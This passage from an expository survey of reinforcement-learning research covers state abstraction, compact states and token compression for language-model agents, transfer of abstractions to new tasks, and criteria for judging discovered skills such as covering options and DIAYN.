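At β = 0, the algorithm merged everything into one abstract state on average, and the agent's value fell about 0.45 short of the expert's. With two abstract states, the agent already came close to the expert. At β = 1, it almost matched the expert, and the example Abel shows has four abstract states, roughly one for each direction of movement. Higher settings of β, such as 2 and 20, produced many more states but no better policy. A version with a random encoder barely improved until β reached 1, which Abel attributes to a harder search.

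Abel then ran Q-learning on the abstractions. With 100 episodes, the agent did best at β = 1. It did much worse at lower settings, which had merged too much, and somewhat worse at higher ones, which left more to learn. With 1,000 episodes, Q-learning did better on the full grid than on any abstraction, because an abstraction permanently rules out some policies. So the right amount of compression depends partly on how much experience the agent will get.

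The expert's behaviour is a narrow standard for judging an abstraction. The four-state result comes close to grouping states by their best action, which can mislead a planner, as in the two-corridor problem. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) adds that an abstraction built from an expert's actions can represent only the policies it was trained on, and is no use for planning new tasks. Its method predicts action values instead.

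### When to add detail

Abel fixes β before learning starts, whereas Rosas lets the agent begin with a coarse abstraction and refine it as it learns. In Rosas's soft state-action abstractions, an encoder gives each state a probability of belonging to each abstract state, and each action a probability of counting as each abstract action. The action probabilities depend on the state, so the abstraction can capture symmetries like the one in walking. A decoder turns abstract state-action pairs back into detailed ones. The abstract problem's rewards and transitions come from decoding a pair, taking one real step, and encoding the result.

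The central theorem splits the error in the agent's value estimates into two parts:

$$\big\|\Gamma\bar V-V^*\big\|_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\underbrace{\big\|\bar T^\dagger\bar V-\bar V\big\|_\infty}_{\text{learning error}}+\underbrace{\Delta_H}_{\text{abstraction error}}\Big]$$

V̄ holds the current estimates for the abstract states, and Γ translates them into estimates for the detailed states. The bars with the ∞ sign mean the largest absolute difference across all states. T̄† performs one more round of updates, so the learning error is how much the estimates would still change. Each state has an average distance from the states that encoding and decoding might put in its place, and the abstraction error Δ_H is the largest of these averages. The distance is a bisimulation metric that compares each action with its closest match.

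The proof uses the fact that the error of any estimate is at most 1/(1−γ) times the change that one exact update would make to it. That change is at most the learning error, which is the change that an update through the abstraction would make, plus the difference between the two updates, which Rosas shows is at most Δ_H.

His rule, which follows from the theorem, is to refine the abstraction as soon as the learning error falls below the abstraction error. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 20 times the sum of the two errors. If the abstraction error is 0.02 and the learning error is 0.2, the bound is 4.4, and nearly all of it comes from the learning error. Once the learning error has also fallen to 0.02, the bound is 0.8, and more practice at the same level of detail can at most halve it.

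To get a range of abstractions to move through, Rosas minimises

$$I(\bar S;S)+\lambda\,I(\bar A;S,A\,|\,\bar S)+\beta\,\bar\Delta$$

S and A are the detailed state and action, and S̄ and Ā are the abstract ones. The first term is the number of bits kept about the state, the second is the number of additional bits that the abstract action keeps, and Δ̄ is the average distortion. The weight λ sets how much action bits count relative to state bits, and is 1 in all the experiments. The agent starts at a low β and raises it each time the rule applies.

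Rosas tested the method on three tasks: a version of Four Rooms with four possible goals, a taxi that has to deliver a passenger, and DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. He measured size as 2 to the power of the rate, so the three-way door grouping counts as 2.8 states instead of 3. The table gives the size of each abstraction as a share of the full problem. The adaptive figures are from when the agent's policy first became optimal.

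| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive rule | Adaptive, states only | Adaptive, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three. The adaptive abstractions are smaller than the exact ones because they may get values wrong wherever this doesn't change the best action. The last two columns show that Four Rooms compresses mostly through its states, while the taxi compresses mostly through its actions because picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places. The taxi also needed fairly high rates before performance improved at all.

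In another test, an agent kept a ring of two to seven computers running. Machines failed more often when their neighbours were down, and the agent could reboot one at a time. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the full information to get 99% of the full return. Rosas also checked what the abstract states encoded, and found 0.97 bits about the number of failed machines and 1.2 bits about the pattern of failures among neighbouring triples. He concludes that the abstractions follow the local structure of outages. But they capture less than half of the information in either feature, so they match that structure only loosely.

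The theorem uses the worst-case distortion, but the agent in the experiments switches according to the average, which is a weaker criterion because it can stay low while a few rare states are badly distorted. Rosas shows that when states are weighted equally, the average guarantees only that the worst case is at most the average times the number of states, which is 501 for the taxi. He also computed all distances from a known model, so we don't yet know how well the rule works for an agent that has to estimate them.

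### What language-model agents can leave out

More detail means a language-model agent uses more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Chittepu and colleagues searched for compact states by rewarding success, penalising tokens, and rejecting any program that cut success in training by more than 10%. The first six rows below are household tasks in the simulated world ALFWorld, and the last four are science tasks in ScienceWorld. Success rates are averages over three runs.

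| Task family | Tokens per call, full history | Tokens per call, compact state | Change | Success, full history | Success, compact state | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 281 | 82 | −71% | 99% | 96% | 278 |
| Look in Light | 296 | 247 | −17% | 98% | 100% | 174 |
| Clean & Place | 519 | 245 | −53% | 70% | 73% | 297 |
| Heat & Place | 555 | 172 | −69% | 78% | 85% | 428 |
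| Cool & Place | 561 | 167 | −70% | 75% | 73% | 358 |
| Two Objects | 430 | 402 | −7% | 92% | 89% | 10 |
| Lifespan | 260 | 136 | −48% | 86% | 92% | 283 |
| Forces | 394 | 412 | +5% | 64% | 69% | 18 |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | −57% | 44% | 46% | 210 |
| Genetics | 401 | 247 | −38% | 69% | 86% | 165 |

The programs for Two Objects and Forces keep only the last 40 steps. Forces episodes never last longer than that, so its program discards nothing. Either these tasks need most of their history or the search missed a better program, and we can't tell which from the results. The table also shows a tradeoff between state size and program length. The compact states that save the most tokens need programs of hundreds of lines, while the two shortest programs save almost no tokens.

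A compact state saves more tokens as the task gets longer. In BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent must find an object in a grid of nine rooms, an episode can last 576 steps. By the last step, the full history was 27,500 tokens long, while the compact state stayed at about 250. The compact state recorded the agent's position and heading, where it last saw the target, and a few doors and failed moves. It saved 95% of tokens on average, with no statistically significant change in success.

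What the agent keeps matters at least as much as how much it keeps. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the compact state with recent steps of the same total length, the agent's success rate was 10 percentage points lower. On the heating tasks, a competing method had a language model summarise the history. This cut the input by 64%, but the agent succeeded only 25% of the time.

The researchers also hid parts of the compact state from the agent, one group of fields at a time. Hiding the record of progress lowered performance by 36 points. On Clean & Place, hiding the flags for which objects were already clean cut success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until time ran out. The agent had never mentioned these flags in its written reasoning, so someone reading it would not have known they were essential. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference because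 the instructions already stated it, so the compact states were not quite minimal.

Agents can compress what they write as well as what they read. In *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took stretches of an agent's output, such as the fixed wording of a tool call, and replaced each with a single new token. They chose stretches that were frequent and followed by predictable text. They then trained the model to make the same predictions from the shortened text as the original model made from the full text.

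With Qwen3-8B, this saved 27% of action tokens on trivia questions, 9% on programming and 3% on web tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, it saved 23%, 10% and 21% on the same tasks. Accuracy was higher than the unmodified model's in five of the six cases, but fell from 73.6% to 72.5% for Llama on trivia.

Huang and colleagues then replaced more and more of the text. On both the trivia and the web tasks, removing boilerplate improved performance at first, but performance collapsed when the replacements began to include search queries, names and other specifics. In one trivia episode, the agent has to search for "Next British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour". A token that stands for one fixed stretch of text can't represent a query that changes with every question, so the search tool no longer gets the words it needs. The decline is sudden because a tool call without its query is useless, however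 good the rest of it is. The level of compression at which performance peaked varied with the task and the model, so a safe level in one setting may be too much in another.

### Unreadable codes and the choice of distortion

None of these measures of size accounts for how understandable an abstraction is. Renaming the abstract states leaves the rate unchanged, and so does storing "door open" and "exactly one of door open and key held" instead of "door open" and "key held". Making an abstraction smaller can even make it harder to read. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied how to simplify world models, the simulated environments in which developers could test an agent before release. They found a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no single world model is best in every respect. The programs that Chittepu and colleagues found are readable because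 the researchers searched only among Python programs, not because they penalised tokens. Condensation, an alternative to compression, also scores how well a description is organised.

A deeper objection is that the distortion function, as *How many clusters?* puts it, "implicitly selects the features that are relevant for the compression". Abel gives the example of inverting or rotating an image. This changes so many pixels that a pixel-based distortion is very large, although the image still shows the same things. With the information bottleneck, someone still has to make this choice by picking Y. Abel and his co-authors picked an expert's actions, Rosas used rewards and transitions, and Chittepu and colleagues used success at the task.

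In the door problem, if Y is the best action, the ideal code keeps the door and the key and drops the person. If Y is whether someone is behind the door, the ideal code keeps only that bit. Each code compresses the same 16 states perfectly for its Y. An agent with the first code will open the door with no record of whether anyone is behind it, even though its rate and distortion both look ideal.

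## Does it help with tasks the agent has not seen?

An abstraction that is ideal for one task can leave out exactly what the next task needs. To test for this, researchers let an agent build an abstraction on some tasks, the source tasks, and then give it others, the target tasks. Walsh and colleagues measure the benefit as a speed-up ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_t\sim D}\left[T(M_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{M_s\sim D,\;M_t\sim D}\left[T(M_t\mid M_s)\right]}$$

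D is a distribution over tasks, and M_t is a target task and M_s a set of source tasks, both drawn from D. T(M_t) is the time the agent needs to find an optimal policy for the target from scratch, and T(M_t | M_s) is the time it needs when it can use what it learned from the source tasks. If the agent needs 1,000 episodes on average without the abstraction and 200 with it, the ratio is 5. A ratio below 1 means the abstraction slows the agent down.

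The ratio leaves out the time the agent spends on the source tasks. Suppose it solves ten source tasks, each as hard as a target task, solely to find its abstraction. With a ratio of 5, each target task takes a fifth of the usual time, so the agent doesn't make up the time it spent on the source tasks until the thirteenth target. The ratio also counts only optimal policies. If the agent never finds one for some of the target tasks, the average time is infinite and the ratio is 0, however well the agent does on the rest.

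### Which features to ignore

The algorithm that Walsh and colleagues propose works on tasks whose states consist of features, like the four facts in the door problem. It has five steps:

1. Solve a sample of source tasks.
2. Group the states of each one, using one of the five classes of exact abstraction.
3. For each task, find the features that the grouping depends on.
4. Keep every feature that matters in at least one source task.
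5. Ignore all other features in the target task, and plan or learn there as usual.

The agent therefore carries over a list of features but no values, which often depend on the size of the problem.

The example is a small grid where a state has four features: the agent's column X, its row Y, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the colour or the counter by one, and each returns to 0 after d steps. Raising the counter always costs 1, while raising the colour costs 1 plus the current colour. Neither action helps the agent collect reward. The target tasks have different values of d.

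| Grouped states share | Features kept | Number of states grows with | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no grouping) | X, Y, colour, counter | d² | 1 |
| The optimal action values | X, Y, colour | d | At least 1 |
| The best action and its value | X, Y | Does not grow | At least 1 |
| The best action only | X | Does not grow | 0 |

The counter drops out first because it affects no reward. The colour drops out next because it affects only the penalty for waiting beside a red wall, and no sensible agent waits. With d = 100, each grid cell stands for 10,000 states in the full problem, 100 in the second row of the table, and one in the third.

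The last class also drops the row, because the best action in the source task depends only on the column. But cells in the same column have different values, and averaging those values misleads the planner, as in the two-corridor problem. The smallest abstraction therefore gets the worst possible score.

Walsh and colleagues prove that the other four classes still guarantee optimal planning in the target task if the number of source tasks is large. They don't say how large, and they warn that the chosen features may not be enough if there are few source tasks or the target is unusual.

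### Merges that are valid in most tasks

Keeping every feature that mattered in any source task is cautious, but after hundreds of tasks it may mean keeping nearly all of them. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) instead allows states to be merged if the merge is valid in most tasks. In its setting, the agent draws a task at random, works on it for a fixed number of steps, and then draws another. The states and actions stay the same across tasks, but the rewards and transition probabilities vary.

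The rule merges two states if they are similar enough in more than a share 1 − δ of a sample of solved tasks. A sample of ln(2/δ)/ε² tasks is enough to estimate, to within ε and with probability 1 − δ, how often two states are similar enough to merge. In the experiments, ε and δ are both 0.1, which means solving 300 tasks first.

Merging states with "similar enough" action values is difficult because state A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart to merge. Finding the smallest valid grouping is then an NP-hard problem, with no known fast algorithm. The researchers avoid this by dividing the range of values into buckets and merging two states only if, for every action, their values fall into the same bucket. This requires only one comparison per pair of states, but it can produce a larger abstraction, because a bucket boundary can split a group in two for each action.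 With four actions, there may be up to 16 times as many groups.

Abel's thesis bounds the expected loss across tasks. At δ = 0.1, the bound allows the agent to lose about 30% of the largest possible return, plus a share of the loss that the same kind of merging causes in a single task. Abel calls the bound loose, but it is too optimistic in one respect, because the proof treats δ as the chance that the whole grouping fails in a task, while the rule checks each pair separately. If ten merges each fail in a different tenth of the tasks, every task contains a bad merge.

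In one experiment, Q-learning collected more reward with these abstractions than without them, mainly because it found good policies sooner. The experiment used a version of Four Rooms where the goal can be in any of three corners and the agent has an extra action that repaints the whole grid in a random colour, which affects nothing else. The gain was larger in a simple open grid with 30 possible goals along the top row.

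Abel then removed the colours and the paint action from a larger Four Rooms. The abstractions still merged about 200 states into about 150, but learning was no faster. So most of the gain in the coloured version probably came from discarding the colours, which the researchers had added for that purpose. He also tried a hand-written abstraction with one abstract state per room, which looks natural to a person but ruined learning in this larger version.

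An abstraction can also do harm even when it keeps everything the best policy needs. Abel's example is a chain of three states where the agent can go left, go right or stay. Staying earns 0.001 in the first two states and 1 in the third, so the best policy is to go right twice and then stay. Merging the first two states has a value loss of zero because the best action in both is to go right.

The learning algorithm in this example, R-Max, treats every action as highly rewarding until it has tried it often enough. It rotates through untested actions in the order left, right, stay, which moves the agent from the first state to the second and back repeatedly. In the full problem, R-Max would count its attempts separately in each state and would soon try going right twice. With the merged state, it counts them together and estimates that no action leads anywhere else, so the agent collects 0.001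 per step forever. The merge stops the agent from exploring here, whereas in the two-corridor problem it misled the planner.

### Predicting rewards instead of preserving one solution

Another approach changes what the abstraction has to preserve. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, call an abstraction reward-predictive if, for every state s and every sequence of actions, the abstract state is enough to predict the expected rewards:

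$$\mathbb{E}[(r_1,\dots,r_t)\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t]=\mathbb{E}[(r_1,\dots,r_t)\mid \phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t]$$

A reward-maximising abstraction, by contrast, only has to yield a good policy for the task at hand. In a three-by-three grid that rewards entering the right-hand column, an agent that always goes right does as well as possible, so a reward-maximising abstraction can merge all nine cells. A reward-predictive abstraction has to keep the three columns separate, because the agent's column determines when the reward will come.

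Suppose the next task rewards a different column and puts a barrier somewhere else. The agent has to know its column to decide between left and right, so the single merged state is useless. The three columns still work because the agent already knows which cells to treat as alike, though it must relearn what each column is worth and how to move between them.

A reward-predictive abstraction can help with new tasks because it has to account for bad courses of action as well as good ones, and an action that is bad in one task may be good in the next. For example, the extra groups that record the penalty for waiting beside a red wall become useful if a later task gives the agent a reason to wait there.

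Lehnert and colleagues tested this without relying on any particular learning algorithm by trying all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states. They scored each grouping on one task, took the best 5% by each criterion, and measured how much reward these earned on other tasks. The reward-predictive groupings earned more on average in all three families of tasks: column worlds, random problems that shared a hidden three-state structure, and grids with varying walls and goals. No grouping could be exact in the grids, because every cell matters for navigation. The advantage there shrank when the groupings had to have only three abstract states.

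In a second test, the agent worked through 20 tasks in a row and could store abstractions for reuse. The tasks were built from two hidden abstractions that occurred 75% and 25% of the time. The agent stored two abstractions and estimated their frequencies correctly when it used the reward-predictive criterion. When it used the reward-maximising criterion, it needed at least four or five to reach the best reward, and with some settings it stored a new one for almost every task.

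In these two tests, the agent could consult the full rules of each task. In a third test, it had to learn from experience in five mazes. Each maze had an irrelevant light or colour signal that doubled the number of states from 100 to 200. The mazes had one of two mirror-image layouts, so a route from one layout was useless in the other. From the third maze on, the reward-predictive agent recognised which earlier abstraction applied and learned faster. The reward-maximising agent reused an abstraction only once, in a maze identical to one it had already solved.

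An older way to transfer knowledge is to reuse successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent expects to encounter if it takes a given action and then follows a given policy. Because they depend on that policy, they carry over well when only the reward changes and the best policy stays similar, but become misleading when the best policy changes. In the mazes, an agent that reused its successor features did worse than one that learned from scratch. Lehnert and colleagues also had agents learn two guitar scales. The reward-predictive agent had learned which positions on the fretboard produce the same note, and it played the second scale correctly after ten episodes. The agent that reused successor features had not mastered it after 25.

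Successor features are still useful for finding the groups. The algorithm in *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) starts with all states in one group and splits it by immediate reward. It then predicts how often the agent will visit each group from each state, separates states that differ in this, and repeats until nothing changes. In a four-by-four column world, it goes from one group to two, three and then four, one for each column. No one has to choose the number of groups in advance. Neural networks make these predictions, so the method also works with images, and it sped up learning in visual control tasks.

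The approach still depends on the rewards of the source task. The three-way grouping of the door states predicts every reward in the original problem, but it omits the person behind the door. If a new task penalises walking into someone, the agent has to build a new abstraction from the full state.

### Leaving the reward out

*Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (Han and Tschiatschek, 2021) avoids this dependence on one reward by grouping states without using rewards. Two states belong together if the agent's skills lead from both to nearly the same places and collect nearly the same features on the way. The features might be "picked up a key" or "opened a door".

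A new task's reward is then just a new weighted sum of the features. For any such reward, Han and Tschiatschek bound the loss from planning with the abstraction by 2κ/(1−γ)², where κ grows with the size of the weights and with the differences between merged states. The guarantee therefore covers every task of this kind with a single abstraction, but it is weak when the weights are large.

One experiment tested a reward-free abstraction in a world of rooms with doors, keys and stars, where the agent had skills for finding a key, finding a star and opening a door. It compared this abstraction with two value-based ones, one that merged states with similar optimal action values and one that merged states with the same best action and a similar value for it. Planning with the reward-free abstraction worked well in every setting with few abstract states. The value-based abstractions did worse when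 the target task had a different reward from the source task. For example, an abstraction built for finding the key was no use for finding the star.

However, the method assumes that all environments share the same features, and someone has to supply them, for instance with an object detector. If the features for the door problem included the door and the key but not the person, no choice of weights could penalize walking into someone. The choice of features now plays the role that the source reward played before.

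### Symbols that move with the agent

In all these experiments, part of the description, such as the list of states or the set of features, stays the same between tasks. A robot that enters a new building has less to rely on. If its symbol for "able to open the door" stands for a range of map positions, the symbol is wrong in any building where the door is somewhere else. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris instead let the agent learn symbols from its own point of view, such as what is directly in front of it. These symbols stay the same from task to task because the agent's sensors do.

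Such symbols are ambiguous on their own. In one example, a robot moves around a building and learns three symbols: a dead end, a junction by a window and a junction by a wall. Each dead end always leads to the same junction, but all dead ends look alike to the robot, so moving inward from one seems to lead at random to a window half the time and a wall half the time. James and colleagues therefore add a number to each symbol to show which place it refers to, and the robot learns new numbers in every building. They prove that the symbols, the numbers and a description of the goal are enough to compute the chance that any plan will succeed.

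The test used ten layouts of a task in which a rod moves past blocks, and ten levels of a game with ladders, doors and treasure. It measured how many samples, each a single use of a skill, the agent needed to learn an accurate model of a new task.

| | First task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rod and blocks | About 600 | About 330 after two tasks |
| Treasure game | About 1,600 | About 900 after four levels, 700 after seven |

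The saving is only about twofold because the agent still has to visit every relevant place at least once to learn the numbers, and it explored at random. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022), a later overview by the same researchers, extends the idea to objects. In Minecraft levels, the agent puts two objects in the same type if its skills affect them in the same way, so a door it can toggle is a different type from a chest it can't. What it learns about one door then applies to all of them.

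A portable description helps only where the new task resembles an old one. A policy over abstract states applies only in the abstract states that both tasks share. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* calls this overlap the transfer cover and proves that, for a certain class of problems, its abstractions permit optimal transfer within it. The cover may be small, so the paper transfers separate skills instead of a policy for the whole task.

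### Tasks larger than any in training

Sometimes the new task is a larger version of the training task. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent never sees its position and learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal or further away. In training it starts within three steps of the goal. In the test it starts much further out, so the starting points do not overlap.

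An agent that memorised what to do after each sequence of moves and signals would soon meet sequences it had never seen. Mustakim and Lehnert bound the resulting loss. If the agent acts optimally after every familiar sequence, the loss is at most

$$\frac{p\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where p is the share of time, discounted, that it spends in unfamiliar situations, and V_max is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9, the bound reaches V_max when p is 10%, and guarantees nothing beyond that. But the agent can compress all these sequences into eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement. It can practise in all eight close to the goal, and they serve equally well at any distance.

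Their main theorem splits the test loss into error from the abstraction and error from what the agent has not yet learned about its abstract states. Having fewer abstract states reduces the second part. This qualifies Abel's finding that Q-learning eventually did better on the full Four Rooms grid than on any compressed version. Abel trained and tested on the same task, where more experience can make up for having more states to learn about. But more practice near the goal does not make up for them if the agent memorises sequences and then starts far away.

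### The choice of tasks

A transfer score depends on both the abstraction and the distribution of tasks used to test it. An abstraction that groups states into columns, for example, is useless if the next task is arranged in rows. Researchers usually choose tasks that contain the structure their method looks for. The coloured rooms had a colour the agent could ignore, and most of the tasks in the reward-predictive experiments shared a hidden abstraction by design. These results show that a method finds shared structure when it exists, but not how often it exists outside the laboratory.

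An agent can limit the damage by keeping the full states as a fallback. In the maze experiment, Lehnert and colleagues had the agent learn with both the full states and its stored abstractions, and rely more on whichever suited the current task. When no abstraction suited the task, the agent lost the speed-up but could still solve the maze.

This works only if the agent notices that its abstraction no longer fits, which is hard when the exceptions are rare. Suppose that in 1% of door tasks, walking into a person carries a penalty of 1. The rule of Walsh and colleagues keeps the person as a feature if any source task includes this penalty. The chance that none does is 90% with ten source tasks and about 5% with 300. The rule of Abel and colleagues, with δ = 0.1, drops the person however many source tasks there are, because ignoring the person is right in 99% of door tasks.

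The three-way grouping, which leaves out the person, then does well on one reasonable score and badly on another. Its average reward across tasks is less than 0.005 below the optimum, because the penalty applies in one task in a hundred and someone is behind the door only half the time. Its speed-up ratio is 0, because an agent that can't tell whether anyone is there will never find the optimal policy in the tasks with the penalty.

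## What makes a set of discovered skills good?

Skills have to be judged as a set, because how useful a skill is depends on which others the agent already has. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which two corridors, each two cells long, meet at a junction, with one more cell between the junction and the goal. Each pass of value iteration carries the goal's value one cell further back, so planning takes four passes.

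A single skill that takes the agent from one chosen cell straight to the goal works best when it starts at the junction, which cuts planning to three passes. With two such skills, the best starting points are the cells just before the junction, one in each corridor, and planning takes two passes. The best pair leaves out the best single skill, and an agent that already has the junction skill can't get below three passes by adding just one more skill.

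*Discovering Temporal Structure* lists benefits that skills might bring: better exploration, working out which decisions led to a reward, reuse in new tasks, better planning, and making the agent's behavior easier for people to understand. It also warns that a skill can be too rigid. An agent with a fixed skill for opening doors may fail at a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The agent can avoid this by keeping its basic actions available, but then each new skill adds another choice to consider. The standards below differ mainly in which of these benefits they measure.

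### Skills that shorten planning

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues define two precise problems about planning time. The first is to find the smallest set of skills that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes. The second is to find, for a fixed number of skills, the set that lets it finish in the fewest passes. In both, each skill starts in exactly one state and stops in exactly one state. Without some restriction on the skills, the first problem would be trivial, because the best skill would be the optimal policy.

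Both problems are NP-hard, even when actions have no random effects. The proof uses set cover, a standard hard problem in which one must choose, from a collection of sets, the fewest that together contain every element. The researchers build a planning problem with one state for each element and one for each set. An element's state leads to the states of the sets that contain it. Each set's state is two steps from the goal, so each element's state is three steps away. Planning can finish in two passes only if every element's state leads to some set's state with a skill that jumps to the goal, so choosing the fewest skills is the same as choosing the fewest sets.

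When actions have no random effects, both problems can be approximated. For the first, Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a set larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. No fast algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. For the second, the guaranteed factor grows so slowly with the number of skills that it is almost constant. When actions have random effects, no fast algorithm for the first problem can guarantee a much better result than adding every candidate skill.

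These algorithms take longer than solving the original problem, so they don't help with planning a single task. The researchers propose them as a benchmark for other methods. In an 11-by-11 Four Rooms grid, they found the optimal sets of up to four skills by trying every combination. The algorithms' approximate sets were nearly as good, and so were skills that started at bottlenecks, the states that lie on many shortest paths. The bottleneck result supports a rule of thumb that earlier researchers had used without proof.

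Counting passes leaves out the work of learning where each skill leads and what reward it collects on the way, which Jinnai and colleagues assume the agent already knows. Each pass also takes longer when there are more skills to compare. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) therefore scores a set by how few skills the agent has to string together to get a high return and how few it has to choose from at each decision. In a version of Four Rooms, its algorithm matched two skills designed by people, and the skills it found seemed to lead to the entrances of rooms.

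### Skills that help the agent explore

An agent in a new environment can't plan how to reach the reward because it doesn't know where the reward is. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park et al., 2019) models such an agent as a random walker on a graph, with a node for each state and an edge between states that are one action apart. The cover time is the expected number of steps the walker needs to visit every state from the worst starting point. The expected number of steps to find the reward is therefore at most the cover time, wherever the reward is.

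The cover time is hard to minimise directly, so the researchers minimise an upper bound on it. For a graph with n states, the bound is approximately

$$\frac{n^2\ln n}{\lambda_2}$$

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the list of edges. λ₂ is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, small if only a few edges connect large parts of the graph, and larger if many edges connect them. Adding a skill adds an edge, which can raise λ₂.

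The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvector that belongs to λ₂. It gives each state a number, and neighbouring states tend to get similar numbers.
2. Take the states with the highest and lowest numbers, which are far apart in the graph, and add a skill in each direction between them.
3. Recompute the eigenvector with the new edge included, and repeat.

These skills are called covering options. The table compares eight of them in Four Rooms with eight eigenoptions, an earlier kind of skill that uses successive eigenvectors of the original graph without recomputing them.

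| Skills added | λ₂ | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eight eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Eight covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Covering options cut the cover time by 39% and eigenoptions by 36%, so recomputing the eigenvector made only a small difference here. The bound is very loose: with 100 states and λ₂ = 0.023, it is about two million steps. A better bound doesn't ensure a shorter cover time, because adding an edge to a graph sometimes increases its cover time. The theory also counts a skill as one step, however many actions it takes, which overstates the benefit of long skills.

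The learning experiments are therefore important additional evidence. In a large maze, Q-learning with covering options found the goal reliably, while the agent with only basic actions never did. Across six test problems, covering options did at least as well as eigenoptions. *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Şimşek, 2023) uses the same kind of graph to divide the states into clusters, with many connections within clusters and few between them, rather than to optimise exploration. It does this at several scales and gives the agent skills for moving between neighbouring clusters. This agent learned much faster than one with eigenoptions in every problem tested except the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but the paper does not compare it with covering options.

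Nobody can write down the whole graph for a video game, so *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate several of the eigenvectors from screen images while the agent plays. Each eigenvector gives two skills, one that learns to increase its estimated value and one that learns to decrease it. This could reward a skill for a slow change it can't influence, such as a countdown timer. To discourage that, the agent must also learn to infer its own actions from changes on the screen, which favours features it can control.

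In ten hard Atari games, learning with these skills raised the median score to 2.51 times that of the same agent without them, and the mean to 1.21 times. In *Private Eye*, the agent learned a skill early in training that reached a key item, which would take about 600 correct decisions in a row using only basic actions. In *Pitfall!*, the agent used skills to cross deadly puddles and climb out of holes but never achieved a positive score, so reaching more of a game is not enough to do well at it. Lintunen and Machado also tested a version that used skills only to explore and did not learn the value of each one. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall.

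### Skills that are easy to tell apart

Another standard asks for variety: an observer who sees which states the agent visits should be able to tell which skill it is using. If Z is the skill and S is a visited state, the objective is the mutual information

$$I(Z;S)=H(Z)-H(Z|S)$$

The first term is high when the agent uses many skills equally often, and the second is low when states give the skill away. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how DIAYN, a well-known method by Eysenbach and colleagues, optimises this. The exact probability of a skill given a state is unknown, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate it. The estimate q(z|s) gives a lower bound:

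$$I(Z;S)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z|s)-\log_2 p(z)\right]$$

The bound holds because a wrong estimate can only lower the average, and it is exact when the discriminator is right. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to guess the skill from the state and teaching each skill to visit states where the discriminator guesses correctly. The quantity in brackets serves as the reward, so no task is needed. DIAYN also rewards randomness in each skill's actions to keep the skill from settling too early on one way of behaving.

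With eight equally likely skills, the mutual information can't exceed 3 bits. A robot reaches this maximum if its skills stop at eight different points, whether they are 10 metres or 1 centimetre apart, as long as its sensors can distinguish them. Once the discriminator can identify every skill with certainty, going further doesn't increase the reward. Going somewhere new can even lower it at first, because the discriminator hasn't learned to recognise the place.

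The same thing can happen at the door. Suppose an agent starts in front of a closed door without the key and has two skills, one that fetches the key and one that waits. The final state always shows which skill the agent used, so the pair gets the full 1 bit, but neither skill opens the door.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case in which each skill visits a single state that no other skill visits. In the paper's maze experiment, DIAYN learned clearly different routes but never reached the right-hand side of the maze. The paper's method adds a reward for visiting states that are new to the current skill, to encourage each skill to keep exploring.

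This objective also limits which policies can be learned, even with perfect training. The mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's distribution over states and the average distribution across all skills. Suppose a robot moves between three rooms and has four policies, which it can also mix. Three of the policies each spend 80% of the time in a different room and 10% in each of the others. The fourth spends 46% in each of the first two rooms and 8% in the third. Using the first three equally often gives an average of one third per room, from which each diverges by 0.66 bits. The fourth diverges by only 0.26 bits, so including it would lower the mutual information. But if a task penalises time in the third room, the fourth policy is the best one. A set of skills can therefore have the highest possible mutual information and still lack the best policy for some task.

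The skills may still be a good place to start learning. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) cites theoretical work by Eysenbach and colleagues suggesting that such methods can find the best initial policy for learning an unknown task. The agent then has to learn the rest of the policy from the task's reward.

### Rewarding distance

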